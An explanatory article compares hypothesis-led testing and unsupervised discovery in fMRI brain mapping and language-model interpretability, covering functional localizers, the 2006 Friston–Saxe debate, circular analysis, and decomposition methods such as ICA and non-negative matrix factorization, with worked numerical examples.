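# Testing for Known Concepts or Discovering Unknown Ones: What Brain Mapping Teaches AI Interpretability

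## What is the difference between testing for a category and discovering one?

Functional brain mapping studies which parts of the brain respond to which sights, sounds and tasks. Interpretability is the comparable study of artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's AI models. Researchers examine the numbers a network computes between input and output and try to work out what they represent. Both fields use two methods. In hypothesis-led work, researchers name a category in advance, such as faces, and test whether some part of the system responds to it. In discovery-led work, they record responses to a large and varied set of inputs, use an algorithm to extract the main patterns, and only then ask what the patterns mean.

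Writers on AI draw the distinction in similar terms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one approach that breaks a network into components and then looks for each component's role, and another that starts from a role and looks for the component that fills it. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) says that concepts are the inputs to some research tasks and the outputs of others. It calls concepts "unknown" when the researcher cannot say beforehand which one will answer the question, so even an ordinary concept can be unknown in this sense. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing beforehand that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

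*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on image-recognition networks has developed much as neuroscience did, starting with single units that seemed to respond to one kind of thing and raising the same questions about what such a unit explains.

### What a brain scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through the blood. The signal rises in an active area because the supply of oxygenated blood exceeds what the area consumes, according to *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* Some of the technique's pioneers had expected active regions to look darker in the image, because busy neurons would use up oxygen, but experiments on people showed the reverse. The blood responds a few seconds after the neurons do, according to *Spatiotemporal patterns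 of spontaneous brain activity*.

A voxel is the smallest volume the scanner measures. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of scans from eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs, a voxel is a cube 1.8 millimeters on a side, which is small for a scanner but still far larger than a neuron. Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015) note in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition* that each voxel reflects the combined response of hundreds of thousands of neurons. If two groups of neurons with different preferences share a voxel, the scanner records only their total response.

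A voxel or region is selective for faces if it responds more strongly to faces than to other kinds of input. Selectivity comes in degrees. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs, 2026) measures it as the difference between a voxel's average response to its preferred category and its average response to all the others, scaled by how much the responses vary. A voxel can score high on this measure and still respond to things outside its preferred category.

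The standard way to look for selectivity is with a contrast, which is the response to one set of inputs minus the response to a comparison set. EvLab's *How do functional localizers work?*, a guide from a laboratory that studies language in the brain, describes finding face regions by contrasting faces with objects, and language regions by contrasting sentences with pronounceable nonwords. The comparison matters as much as the target. Nonwords look and sound like language but carry no meaning, so subtracting the response to them removes much of the response to print or speech itself. A functional localizer is a fixed contrast of this sort that researchers use to find a region in each participant before testing anything else, a practice some have criticized.

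### What researchers read inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The network's layers transform this list one after another until the model can predict what comes next. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or artificial neuron. Researchers can record every activation exactly, whereas fMRI measures brain activity indirectly through blood flow. But a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, so studying units one at a time reveals less than early researchers hoped.

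A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept they have labeled in advance. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept, run them through the model, and save the activations from every layer. A training algorithm then finds a weight for each unit so that the weighted sum separates the two sets of examples. Researchers test the probe on examples not used in training. The weights define a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mix of units, and researchers read the probe's output as the strength of the concept in a given layer (*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, 2026). A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations but, as Hu and colleagues stress, does not show that the model uses it.

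A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train, without labels, to break a model's activations into parts and reconstruct them. It must express each list of activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. Researchers limit the sum to a few features because a large body of text may touch on a vast number of concepts, but any one sentence touches on only a handful. A feature is again a direction in activation space, but here training finds it, with no concept specified beforehand. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a name based on what they have in common. Peng and colleagues cite early examples such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers." They also describe checking a name by having a language model mark which texts contain the proposed concept, then measuring how well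 the marks agree with the feature's actual values.

### One table, two ways to read it

These methods all work on a table of responses, with one row for each stimulus and one column for each voxel or unit. In the study by Norman-Haignere and colleagues, the table had 165 rows, one per everyday sound, and 11,065 columns, one per voxel, pooled from ten listeners. For a language model, the rows are tokens or passages of text and the columns are units. The tables are similar enough that a method developed in one field can be used in the other. For example, *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky et al., 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on voxel responses to photographs, treating the voxels as interpretability researchers treat the units of a network.

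A small invented example shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose a person looks at two faces and two houses while a scanner records three voxels. Voxel 1 contains only neurons that respond to faces, voxel 2 only neurons that respond to houses, and voxel 3 an equal mixture of both.

| Stimulus | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Face B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| House A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
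| House B | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average for faces minus average for houses** | **4** | **−4** | **0** |

The contrast in the bottom row detects voxel 1 and, with the sign reversed, voxel 2. It is zero for voxel 3, even though half of that voxel's active neurons respond only to faces. Contrasting all four pictures with a blank screen would not reveal these neurons either. If the blank screen produced no response, that contrast would give 2 for all three voxels.

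A decomposition analyzes the whole table at once. It looks for a few shared patterns, called components, whose weighted sums can explain the many responses. Here two components are enough. One responds 1 to each face and 0 to each house, and the other does the reverse. Voxel 1 is 4 times the face component, voxel 2 is 4 times the house component, and voxel 3 is 2 times each, added together. The algorithm finds these components without labels. A person names them "face" and "house" afterward by looking at which pictures drive each one.

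Even in this simple case, a voxel full of neurons that respond equally to any picture would look the same in the table as a true mixture, since both give 2, 2, 2, 2. A different pair of components also reproduces all twelve numbers exactly, with one responding 1 to everything and the other responding 1 to faces and −1 to houses. An algorithm needs a further assumption to prefer one pair over the other, such as that no response may be negative.

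The three columns could also be units in a network. A probe trained with the labels "face" and "house" would typically put a positive weight on unit 1, a negative weight of the same size on unit 2, and no weight on unit 3, the same pattern as the contrast. A sparse autoencoder receives the rows without labels. Both face rows are 4, 0, 2 and both house rows are 0, 4, 2, so the autoencoder could describe each row with one active feature, either a face feature or a house feature, and both features would include unit 3.

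Voxels like the third one exist. Norman-Haignere and colleagues found a component of the auditory cortex that responded strongly to music and weakly to nearly everything else, but even the most music-selective individual voxels showed this preference much less clearly, apparently because components overlap within voxels. In the tenth of voxels where the music component was most significant, it accounted for only about half of the total weight, while the speech component accounted for 70 percent in the voxels where it was most significant. This difference may explain why earlier researchers, who looked at voxels one by one, found selectivity for speech much more readily than for music.

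### What each approach can get wrong

Hypothesis-led work can miss whatever nobody thought to test. Khosla, Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, make this criticism of decades of vision research, including their field's best-known results. Researchers had established regions for faces, places, bodies and words, but they had tested fairly few categories, and those findings could not show what else was there. In MIT News' *These neurons have food on the brain*, Kanwisher, who discovered face-selective regions more than 20 years earlier, also asked how to know that a selectivity is a major feature of the visual system and "not something we found just because we were looking for it." Conway and Loggia (2026), in *The cortical canvas*, suggest that the design of a contrast may commit researchers in advance to one way of thinking about the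 cortex.

A researcher can miss a category even after thinking to test it, through an unlucky choice of stimuli or because the relevant neurons share voxels with others. Khosla and colleagues found an unexpected response to food, a category that Downing and Kanwisher had tested in 1999. They had rejected it because textures made of food drew no stronger response than similar textures made of other things.

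The gap between what people expect and what is there may be wider in AI models. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would probably add the numbers and carry. The network used Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect. A probe for carrying would have been a sensible first test, but it would have missed the mechanism.

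Discovery-led work runs the opposite risk of returning patterns that nobody can interpret. Norman-Haignere and colleagues say that components are not guaranteed to be interpretable, although all six of theirs were. Khosla and colleagues extracted about 20 components from each person's visual cortex, but only five were consistent across people. The rest may reflect noise, individual differences or real structure that has no simple name, and researchers can't tell which from the decomposition alone.

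Wasserman and colleagues built a dictionary of about 1,300 visual concepts from descriptions of their most coherent brain patterns, then scored how consistently the images that drove each pattern showed each concept. With measured scans alone, their sparse autoencoders found a pattern scoring above 0.5 for an average of 104 concepts per person, and above 0.8 for only 18. Adding predicted brain responses to about 120,000 more images raised those counts to 219 and 51. The low counts were evidently due in part to a shortage of data, but most concepts in the dictionary still had no well-matched pattern. Because these are counts of concepts, they give little indication of what share of all the patterns a person could interpret.

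Discovery-led methods are also limited by which rows someone chooses for the table, which is easy to overlook because these methods are often called "hypothesis-free." No algorithm can separate a response to faces from a response to houses if every picture contains both. Sharkey and colleagues report a similar effect in language models, where sparse autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had one.

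### How studies combine them

Most studies mix the two approaches. Van Dyck and colleagues started from known categories, using a localizer to pick out areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes. They then ran a decomposition inside each area to discover what else it responded to. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* calls its modeling "hypothesis-neutral" but acknowledges that prior knowledge guided the choice of regions.

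Other studies run in the opposite order. After finding their speech and music components, Norman-Haignere and colleagues played listeners recordings cut into short segments and shuffled, which preserved the local sound but destroyed the longer structure. The speech component responded less to scrambled speech than to intact speech, and the music component less to scrambled music, consistent with their hypothesized roles. In AI research, researchers commonly start with a task that people have defined, break the model's activations into sparse autoencoder features, and then intervene on those features to find which ones affect performance. An unsupervised method produces the features, but a person has already chosen the task they are supposed to explain.

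## How does a functional localizer work, and what did its critics object to?

The best-known region that researchers find with a functional localizer is the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. By 2006, localizers were so common in vision research that journal reviewers were asking for them, and *NeuroImage* published a blunt debate over whether reviewers should. In *A critique of functional localizers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) concluded that localizer scans can be unnecessary and sometimes give a biased picture of the brain. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) defended the method in *Divide and conquer*, and Friston and Henson (2006) replied in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*.

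### Finding the region, then testing it

The procedure has three steps. First, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (*The fusiform face area*, 1997) scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and at assorted common objects, and compared the two responses. In 12 of the 15, an area in the fusiform gyrus responded significantly more to faces. Second, the researchers marked out this area in each person using that person's own scan. An area whose borders are defined by how the tissue responds is called a functional region of interest.

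The third step was to measure how the region responded to new conditions. In each of five people, it responded more to two-tone images of faces than to scrambled versions of them, and more to photographs of faces than of houses. In five other people, it responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to human hands. This last result held when participants had to match consecutive pictures, which made them attend closely to both the hands and the faces. A region that responded to anything human, or to anything people were examining carefully, should have responded just as strongly to the hands.

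*Functional specificity in the human brain* (Kanwisher, 2010) reports that the fusiform face area responds about twice as strongly to faces as to anything else. For example, the signal might rise 2 percent above its resting level for a face and 1 percent for an object. The area also responds to cartoon faces, cat faces and imagined faces. Kanwisher bases the case for specialization on dozens of such follow-up measurements, which researchers could make because a short scan finds the region in almost anyone.

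The result still depends on what faces are compared with. *Properties of face localizer activations and their application* (2019) reports that contrasting faces with houses or landscapes revealed the area in both hemispheres, while contrasting them with mixed objects revealed it only in the right. The location of the strongest response was highly reproducible in the right hemisphere, but in the left it was reproducible in only about half of cases.

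A localizer also leaves open what the region is for. Most people are experts at telling faces apart but not spoons, so a region that responds more to faces than to objects may be responding to expertise. Kanwisher thinks later experiments refuted this explanation, but Gauthier (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account*, still defended it twenty years after the first paper.

### Why anatomy does not align people

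Researchers usually compare brains by stretching each scan to fit a standard template and using the template's coordinates. Saxe and colleagues compare this to looking for the Gulf Stream by longitude and latitude, even though the point where the current leaves the coast can move by a hundred kilometers. Even the primary visual cortex, which lies along the same groove in everyone, has different template coordinates in different people.

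Aligning brains by their folds improves the fit for early visual areas, but Saxe and colleagues report that it does little better than plain coordinates for category-selective regions in the temporal lobe. The folds also do not reliably follow the borders between areas with different cell structure. EvLab's *What are the advantages of functional localizers over traditional group-averaging methods?* gives the same reason for locating language regions separately in each person.

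Poor alignment makes a region look less selective than it is. Suppose a face region responds 2 to faces and 1 to objects, while the cortex next to it responds 1 to both. If a fixed coordinate falls inside the region in half of the participants and beside it in the other half, the group average there is 1.5 for faces and 1 for objects, so the measured preference for faces is half the true one. In real data, Saxe and colleagues found that the fusiform face area was less selective when they defined it from the group than when they defined it in each person.

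Friston and Henson accept that brains vary but deny that this justifies a localizer, because a researcher can analyze each person's scan voxel by voxel without a template or a separate localizer session. They add that localizers can hide important differences between people. If some people use one region for a task and others use a different one, a purely functional definition treats the two as the same region.

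### How much power does a localizer add?

A whole-brain analysis tests every voxel, so some voxels pass by chance. With 20,000 voxels and the usual cutoff of p < 0.05, about 1,000 would pass even if no part of the brain responded differently to the two conditions. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of tests. The cutoff becomes 0.05 / 20,000 = 0.0000025 for the whole brain, and 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 if a researcher tests only the average responses of five regions.

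The difference can decide whether a study finds anything. The table below is for a hypothetical study with a real effect 3.5 times as large as its standard error (the typical error in measuring it), a one-sided test, and regions of 100 voxels each.

| What the researcher tests | Number of tests | Cutoff | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every voxel in the brain | 20,000 | 0.0000025 | 14% |
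| Every voxel inside five regions | 500 | 0.0001 | 41% |
| The average of each of five regions | 5 | 0.01 | 88% |

Saxe and colleagues call this a "massive increase in statistical power." They suspect that many researchers find the whole-brain correction too harsh and skip it. In a database of imaging papers, 49 percent of the 1,705 recent articles that reported p-values for brain locations reported only uncorrected ones.

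Friston and Henson respond to the claim about power with "This is nonsense." They argue that power depends on how much of the brain a researcher searches, and that anyone can restrict a voxel-by-voxel analysis to a small volume. They are right about the gain from the first row of the table to the second, which requires only deciding where to look. The further gain in the third row comes from reducing each region to a single number, and they object to that step for a separate reason, discussed below. The table also understates the benefit of averaging in a uniform region, because averaging reduces noise.

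The two sides also disagree about negative results. Saxe and colleagues say that whole-brain analyses are especially poor at showing that a region does not respond to something. Friston and Henson reply that no conventional significance test can establish the absence of an effect, with or without a localizer. They are right, but a precise measurement in a region chosen beforehand can show that any effect is small.

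### Circular analysis

Saxe and colleagues' third argument concerns the bias introduced by what they call "voxel-sniffing." A researcher predicts that a region will respond more to task A than to task B, searches the area for the voxel that best fits the prediction, and then presents that voxel's response as evidence. Any noise that made the voxel fit the prediction better also inflates the reported effect.

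To see how large the bias can be, suppose 20,000 voxels contain only noise, and their measured effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top 1 percent, about 200 voxels, have values above roughly 2.33. Their average equals the height of the curve at that cutoff divided by the fraction selected, or 0.0267 / 0.01 = 2.67. A graph of these voxels would show an effect of about 2.7 standard deviations where none exists. If the researcher scans the person again and measures the same 200 voxels, the expected average is zero. If the noise is independent across voxels, the new average will usually fall within 0.14 of zero.

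Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues named this error circular analysis, or "double dipping," in a 2009 paper. The error is using the same data to select a region and to measure its effect. Doing so also exaggerates real effects, so Kanwisher's figure of a twofold response to faces would mean little if it came from the data used to find the region. She therefore insists that researchers measure selectivity in separate data.

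Researchers can apply this remedy within a single experiment by splitting the data into parts, using some to find the region and the rest to measure its response. In *An algorithmic method for functionally defining regions of interest*, Julian, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) scanned each person four times in one session. They used the last three runs to locate the regions and the first to measure their responses.

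### The missing cells

A factorial design tests every combination of two or more factors. If the factors are the stimulus (faces or objects) and the task (one memory task or another), a full design has four conditions, or cells. Researchers can then measure the main effect of each factor (the average difference it makes) and the interaction (whether the effect of one factor changes with the other). Friston and colleagues' central claim is that a localizer study is often a factorial design with some cells removed.

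Suppose a localizer compares faces with objects while people do a memory task, and the main experiment then shows only faces during a new task. These invented numbers are the responses of one region:

| | Memory task (localizer) | New task (main experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Objects | 1.0 | not measured |

If the missing number is 0.5, the region prefers faces by the same amount in both tasks. If it is 1.5, the preference has disappeared in the new task. The study's data are consistent with both cases, so a researcher who still calls the region face-selective is assuming the first. Friston and Henson think selectivity often depends on context, and they also use the example of a face localizer whose task differs from that of the main experiment.

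Saxe and colleagues cite evidence that the position and selectivity of these regions are very consistent within and between scanning sessions. But repeating a localizer shows only that its result is stable under the same conditions. Kanwisher herself notes that attention can strongly change activity in the fusiform face area, which gives the critics' concern some support. Researchers can address this concern by including objects in the main experiment whenever their conclusion depends on whether the region still responds more to faces than to objects.

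Friston and Henson would go further and put the localizer contrast inside the main experiment. Saxe and colleagues object that this brings back circularity, because the same data would be used both to find the region and to estimate the main effect. Friston and Henson call this "a remarkable statement." They argue that only the localizing effect would be biased, that nobody would use it to test itself, and that the other main effect and the interaction would be unbiased.

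The arithmetic supports them if all four cells are filled and equally noisy. Noise that raises the response to faces in the memory task raises both the face effect and the memory-task effect, while noise that raises the response to faces in the new task raises the face effect but lowers the memory-task effect. These influences cancel on average, so choosing voxels with a large face effect does not favor voxels with a large memory-task effect.

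However, researchers sometimes need an unbiased estimate of the localizing effect itself. Saxe and colleagues give the example of the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes. After finding it, Epstein and Kanwisher (1998) ran a second experiment with furnished rooms, the same rooms emptied, and the furniture alone. The region responded as strongly to the empty rooms as to the furnished ones, which suggested that spatial layout was enough to explain its response. This comparison required a new measurement of the response to furnished rooms, because the researchers had used the first measurement to help select the voxels.

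Saxe and colleagues argue that filling every cell of a factorial design can waste scanning time on conditions nobody cares about and leave fewer trials for the ones that matter. Friston and Henson answer that analyzing all the data together gives a more precise estimate of the noise, and that splitting the data always reduces statistical power. Both points can be true of the same study, because combining the data makes better use of a given set of scans but doesn't determine which conditions are worth scanning.

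### What an average can hide

A localizer study typically averages all the voxels in a region. Friston and Henson point out that this average is an unbiased measure of the region's response only if the region responds uniformly. Suppose half of its voxels respond more to upright faces than to inverted ones, and the other half do the reverse to the same degree. The average difference is then zero, so a researcher would conclude that orientation doesn't affect the region's response, even though it affects every voxel.

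Saxe and colleagues agree that researchers should test whether a region is uniform. They add that analyses of single voxels face the same difficulty, since each voxel already averages over many neurons. The critics prefer a weighted average whose weights come from the main pattern of variation inside the region, which amounts to a small decomposition. Saxe and colleagues warn that this pattern may describe only part of the region, and that the part may differ from person to person. A plain average is easier to interpret, but it discards the information that would show whether the region is uniform.

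Friston and Henson also argue that measuring a single region can't establish specificity, because many unexamined regions may respond the same way. In a 2010 review, Kanwisher distinguishes two meanings of "specificity." Functional specificity means that a region responds selectively to one kind of input, which researchers can test by measuring that region alone. Regional specificity means that one kind of input activates that region more than other regions, so testing it requires measuring those regions too.

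Saxe and colleagues' solution is to measure several regions at once. They describe three neighboring regions that respond to still photographs of bodies. Only one, the extrastriate body area in the right hemisphere, responded more to body parts seen from another person's viewpoint than from one's own. A whole-brain analysis of twelve people had missed this small effect, but laboratories in Wales and the United States each found it with localizers, using different stimuli and scanners.

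Friston and Henson reply that a whole-brain analysis is equivalent to performing every possible region analysis, so localizers add nothing to it. The body-area result is evidence against this in practice, but it doesn't refute the logic, since a voxel-by-voxel search confined to the same small areas might have found the effect too. Their complaint that naming a region narrows attention is harder to dismiss. The standard contrast of faces with objects also activates occipital and superior temporal regions, yet they note that a non-expert will typically say that faces are processed in "the FFA." Saxe and colleagues defend naming regions by arguing that a name is "a tool, not a conclusion," but the name "FFA" seems to have narrowed what many people look for.

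### Haxby's evidence for distributed codes

Five years before the exchange, another group, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), had questioned whether the regions with the largest responses were the right thing to study. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, they scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled images. They split each person's scans into even and odd runs and recorded the pattern of response across the voxels for each category. They then checked whether, for example, the even-run pattern for chairs was more similar to the odd-run pattern for chairs than to the one for shoes.

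The response patterns identified the right category in 96 percent of pairwise comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. When Haxby and colleagues removed all the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories, accuracy fell only to 94 percent. With only the voxels that responded most strongly to faces, accuracy was still 83 percent, and it was better than chance for every category except shoes. Haxby and colleagues concluded that the fusiform face area is part of a wider representation of all objects, rather than dedicated to faces, and that weak responses in this representation carry information as well as strong ones. Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004), in *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, later tested the idea with a neural network classifier, which generalized with 83 percent accuracy.

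In reply, Saxe and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which Spiridon and Kanwisher applied the same kind of analysis to the fusiform face area. The pattern there distinguished faces from other objects but did not distinguish those other objects from each other, such as bottles from shoes. The disagreement may come partly from how each group chose its voxels. Haxby and colleagues used all the ventral temporal voxels that responded most to faces, rather than an area marked out by a localizer.

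Even if the face area carries information about shoes, the brain may not use it, just as a language model may not use information that a linear probe can read. Brain damage provides more direct evidence about what the brain uses. Kanwisher notes that damage at roughly the location of the fusiform face area can selectively impair face perception, and Haxby and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain such cases. They also question whether damage confined to one of these regions is ever enough to cause the impairment.

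Haxby's results show that a region's strongest response does not fully describe it. A localizer ranks stimuli by how much they raise the region's average response, and two categories can raise that average equally while producing different patterns across the voxels.

### Did functional regions disappear?

Friston and Henson suspected that functional regions of interest "will have disappeared" once imaging practice moves on, because the questions they are used to address are too limited. They wrote that high-resolution imaging and the analysis of fine-scale patterns were already undermining the use of these regions.

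Twenty years later, researchers still use functional localizers. One early weakness was that someone had to judge by eye which cluster of voxels counted as the region, and experts sometimes disagreed about whether a cluster was the fusiform face area or its neighbor, the occipital face area. Julian and colleagues replaced this judgment with an algorithm that Fedorenko and others had developed for language regions. It overlays the localizer maps of many people, counts how many people show a response at each voxel, and divides the resulting map into parcels around its peaks. Each person's region is then the set of voxels within a parcel that pass the threshold in that person's scan, so its exact location can vary between people within the parcel.

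Using parcels drawn from 30 people, the algorithm found the right fusiform face area in 93 percent of those people. Julian and colleagues then compared the algorithm with three expert coders on five new people. The algorithm's version of the area averaged 146 voxels, compared with 149, 134 and 128 for the experts, and its center was within 2 millimeters of theirs in every direction.

The algorithm makes the choice of borders repeatable, but researchers still set its parameters. When Julian and colleagues smoothed the overlap map less, the face area split into two parcels. Forty-seven percent of people had a response in both, 29 percent only in the front one and 17 percent only in the back one. The number of face areas depended partly on the smoothing setting, so Julian and colleagues advise trusting divisions that survive changes in such settings. Researchers also choose to contrast faces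 with objects, so automating the borders does not make the localizer a method of discovery.

Researchers now use localizers for much more than faces. In its language studies, EvLab often adds localizers for social reasoning and general problem-solving in the same session. AI researchers have adapted the method to find units in language models. Kanwisher (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, attributes the first paper's influence more to the method than to the finding about faces. These examples show that researchers kept using the method, but not what share of imaging studies use it, and Kanwisher and EvLab are not neutral sources.

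The critics were more accurate about how practice would change. EvLab now runs a whole-brain analysis of each person alongside every region analysis, and expects to abandon, split or merge some of its regions as evidence accumulates. Other researchers have checked the selectivity for faces, places and bodies with unsupervised methods, which need no localizer, and some, like van Dyck and colleagues, combine these methods with localizers.

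## How does unsupervised decomposition work, and what has it found in cortex?

Researchers have used decomposition to check whether the regions for faces, places and bodies are well known only because people kept testing for them. It has also revealed responses that few people expected, including one to music and one to song. As the example of faces and houses showed, more than one set of components can fit the same table, so the results depend partly on how the algorithm chooses among them.

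### Splitting a table in two

Call the table of responses X. A decomposition approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

X ≈ RW

R contains the response profiles, with one row per stimulus and one column per component. W contains the weights, with one row per component and one column per voxel. A voxel's response to a stimulus is the sum of the components' responses to that stimulus, each multiplied by the component's weight in that voxel. In the 2015 study of hearing by Norman-Haignere and colleagues, X had about 1.8 million entries, while R and W together had about 67,000 with six components.

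Written out in this way, the two solutions mentioned earlier for the example of two faces, two houses and three voxels are:

| Component | Response to Face A, Face B, House A, House B | Weight in voxels 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution 1:** faces | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 2 |
| **Solution 1:** houses | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 4, 2 |
| **Solution 2:** faces plus houses | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Solution 2:** faces minus houses | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2, −2, 0 |

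Voxel 1's response to a face is 4. Solution 1 gives 1 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4, and solution 2 gives 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. The two solutions also agree on every other entry, but solution 1 suggests that some neurons respond to faces and others to houses, while solution 2 suggests a general response to pictures, plus a scale that runs from houses to faces.

There are infinitely many other solutions. If T is any invertible square matrix, then RW = (RT)(T⁻¹W), so the profiles RT with the weights T⁻¹W fit exactly as well as the originals. Solution 2 comes from solution 1 when the rows of T are (1, 1) and (1, −1). So a researcher can't tell from a good fit alone that the components are the right ones.

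### How each method chooses a solution

Principal component analysis first finds the component that accounts for as much of the table as possible. Each later component accounts for as much of the remainder as possible while being at right angles to the earlier ones. For the small table as it stands, this gives solution 2. "Faces plus houses" accounts for 60 percent of the sum of the squared responses, and "faces minus houses" accounts for the other 40 percent. The example contains only face neurons and house neurons, so neither component matches a group of neurons.

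Independent component analysis chooses a decomposition based on how the weights are distributed across voxels. The sum of independent quantities has a distribution closer to a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) than the quantities themselves do. So if the weights for each group of neurons do not follow a bell curve, the weights for a mixture of groups will be closer to one. The algorithm can therefore recover the groups by searching for the weights that least resemble a bell curve.

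For example, suppose face neurons occupy a random tenth of all voxels, house neurons independently occupy another random tenth, and each group has the same weight wherever it appears. Excess kurtosis is one measure of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, which has a value of 0. It is 5.1 for either group alone but only 2.6 for their sum or difference, so the algorithm would return "faces" and "houses" rather than the sum and difference.

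In their version of this method, Norman-Haignere and colleagues reduced their data to six principal components, then rotated the components two at a time until the weights were as far from a bell curve as possible. They measured this distance with negentropy, J(y) = H(y_gauss) − H(y), where H is entropy and y_gauss is a bell curve with the same variance as the weights y. A bell curve has the highest entropy possible for its variance, so J is zero for a bell curve and positive for any other distribution. Unlike kurtosis, negentropy also detects lopsided distributions.

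The method fails if the true weights follow a bell curve, because every rotation then looks the same. Norman-Haignere and colleagues tested for this in separate data and found that the weights of all six components were lopsided and more concentrated in a few voxels than bell-curve weights would be. Their algorithm also assumed that the weights of different components were uncorrelated, which may not be true of real groups of neurons. A second algorithm without that assumption produced very similar components.

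Non-negative matrix factorization forbids negative numbers in both R and W, which excludes "faces minus houses." Van Dyck and colleagues chose it for their study of face, body and scene areas because its components can only add to a response, so they cannot cancel each other. Scanner responses can fall below their baseline, so the team first had to shift all the data upward until no value was negative.

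In the small table, this rule leaves only "faces" and "houses" because voxels 1 and 2 each respond to just one category. If voxel 1 instead responded 3 to faces and 1 to houses, and voxel 2 did the reverse, the profiles 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 3, 3 would reproduce the table without negative numbers, but so would "faces" and "houses." To help choose between such solutions, researchers often add a preference for sparse ones, in which most values are near zero.

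Clustering makes the stronger assumption that every voxel belongs to one group and shares that group's profile. It would put voxel 3 in a group of its own that responds equally to everything. If the researcher allowed only two groups, voxel 3 would fit the face group and the house group equally well. Its results are easy to read, but clustering can't separate two groups of neurons inside one voxel.

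### How many components?

Adding components always improves the fit to the data already collected, because the extra ones can describe noise. Researchers therefore hide part of the table, fit the components to the rest, and test how well those components predict the hidden part. In the hearing study, predictions were best with six components, which explained more than 80 percent of the variation that repeated from scan to scan. Norman-Haignere and colleagues warn that this does not mean the auditory cortex has only six dimensions. The number also depends on the scanner's resolution, the noise, and how much the sounds differ from one another.

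To choose the number of components, Van Dyck and colleagues held out images and voxels at the same time. They divided the table of images and voxels into four blocks, fitted components to one block, and used the two adjoining blocks to predict the fourth. They tried 1 to 100 components in steps of three and kept the number with the smallest average error over five random divisions.

Their algorithm could also give different results when started from different random numbers. They ran it 100 times for each area in each person, discarded outlying runs, grouped similar components and took the median of each group. They then kept the components they could match across all four participants, which left 8 to 20 per area. The matching rule was lenient. Profiles only had to correlate at more than 0.3 on average, and two profiles that correlate at 0.3 share just 9 percent of their variance. The features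 that sparse autoencoders learn from language models are similarly unstable.

### Do faces, places and bodies still stand out?

In 2010, Danial Lashkari and colleagues clustered voxels by their responses to pictures from eight categories. Selectivity for faces, places and bodies appeared among the five profiles that were most consistent across people. The researchers also divided each category into separate sets of images and gave the algorithm no information about which sets belonged together. It still produced profiles that responded strongly to every set of faces, every set of places or every set of bodies. But the researchers had chosen the eight categories beforehand, and every measurement was an average over a block of similar pictures.

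Vul, Lashkari and colleagues (2012), in *Data-driven functional clustering reveals dominance of face, place, and body selectivity*, removed that averaging. They scanned 11 people who each saw 69 images of animals, bodies, cars, faces, scenes, shoes, tools, trees and vases. Each image drifted left or right for 1.5 seconds, and participants pressed a button to report the direction. The algorithm received each voxel's response to each image, but not the image categories or the voxel's position in the brain. Even if a voxel could respond to an image only strongly or weakly, 69 images would allow about 6 × 10²⁰ different response profiles.

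Vul and colleagues first scaled each voxel's 69 responses to the same overall length, so that a voxel near a large blood vessel would not count for more than one with the same preferences but a weaker signal. They then asked a clustering algorithm for ten groups. Such an algorithm always returns the number of groups requested, even from noise, so they needed a way to tell which groups were real.

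They clustered everyone's voxels together, clustered each person's voxels separately, and paired each person's profiles with the group's so that the average correlation was as high as possible. A profile's consistency score was its average correlation across people. Because the procedure looks for the best match, these scores would be above zero even for meaningless data. They therefore used a permutation test, which compares a result with what the same analysis produces from scrambled data.

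They shuffled the images' labels differently for each person to find out how high the scores could go by chance. Image 1 might be a face for one participant and a scene for another. This preserved the structure within each person's data but destroyed whatever the participants had in common. They repeated the analysis on many shuffled versions and compared the resulting scores with the real ones. This is a harder test than a comparison with pure noise, because each shuffled dataset still contains clear groups of voxels. Seven of the ten profiles passed, each with p < 0.001, while the other three looked no better than chance.

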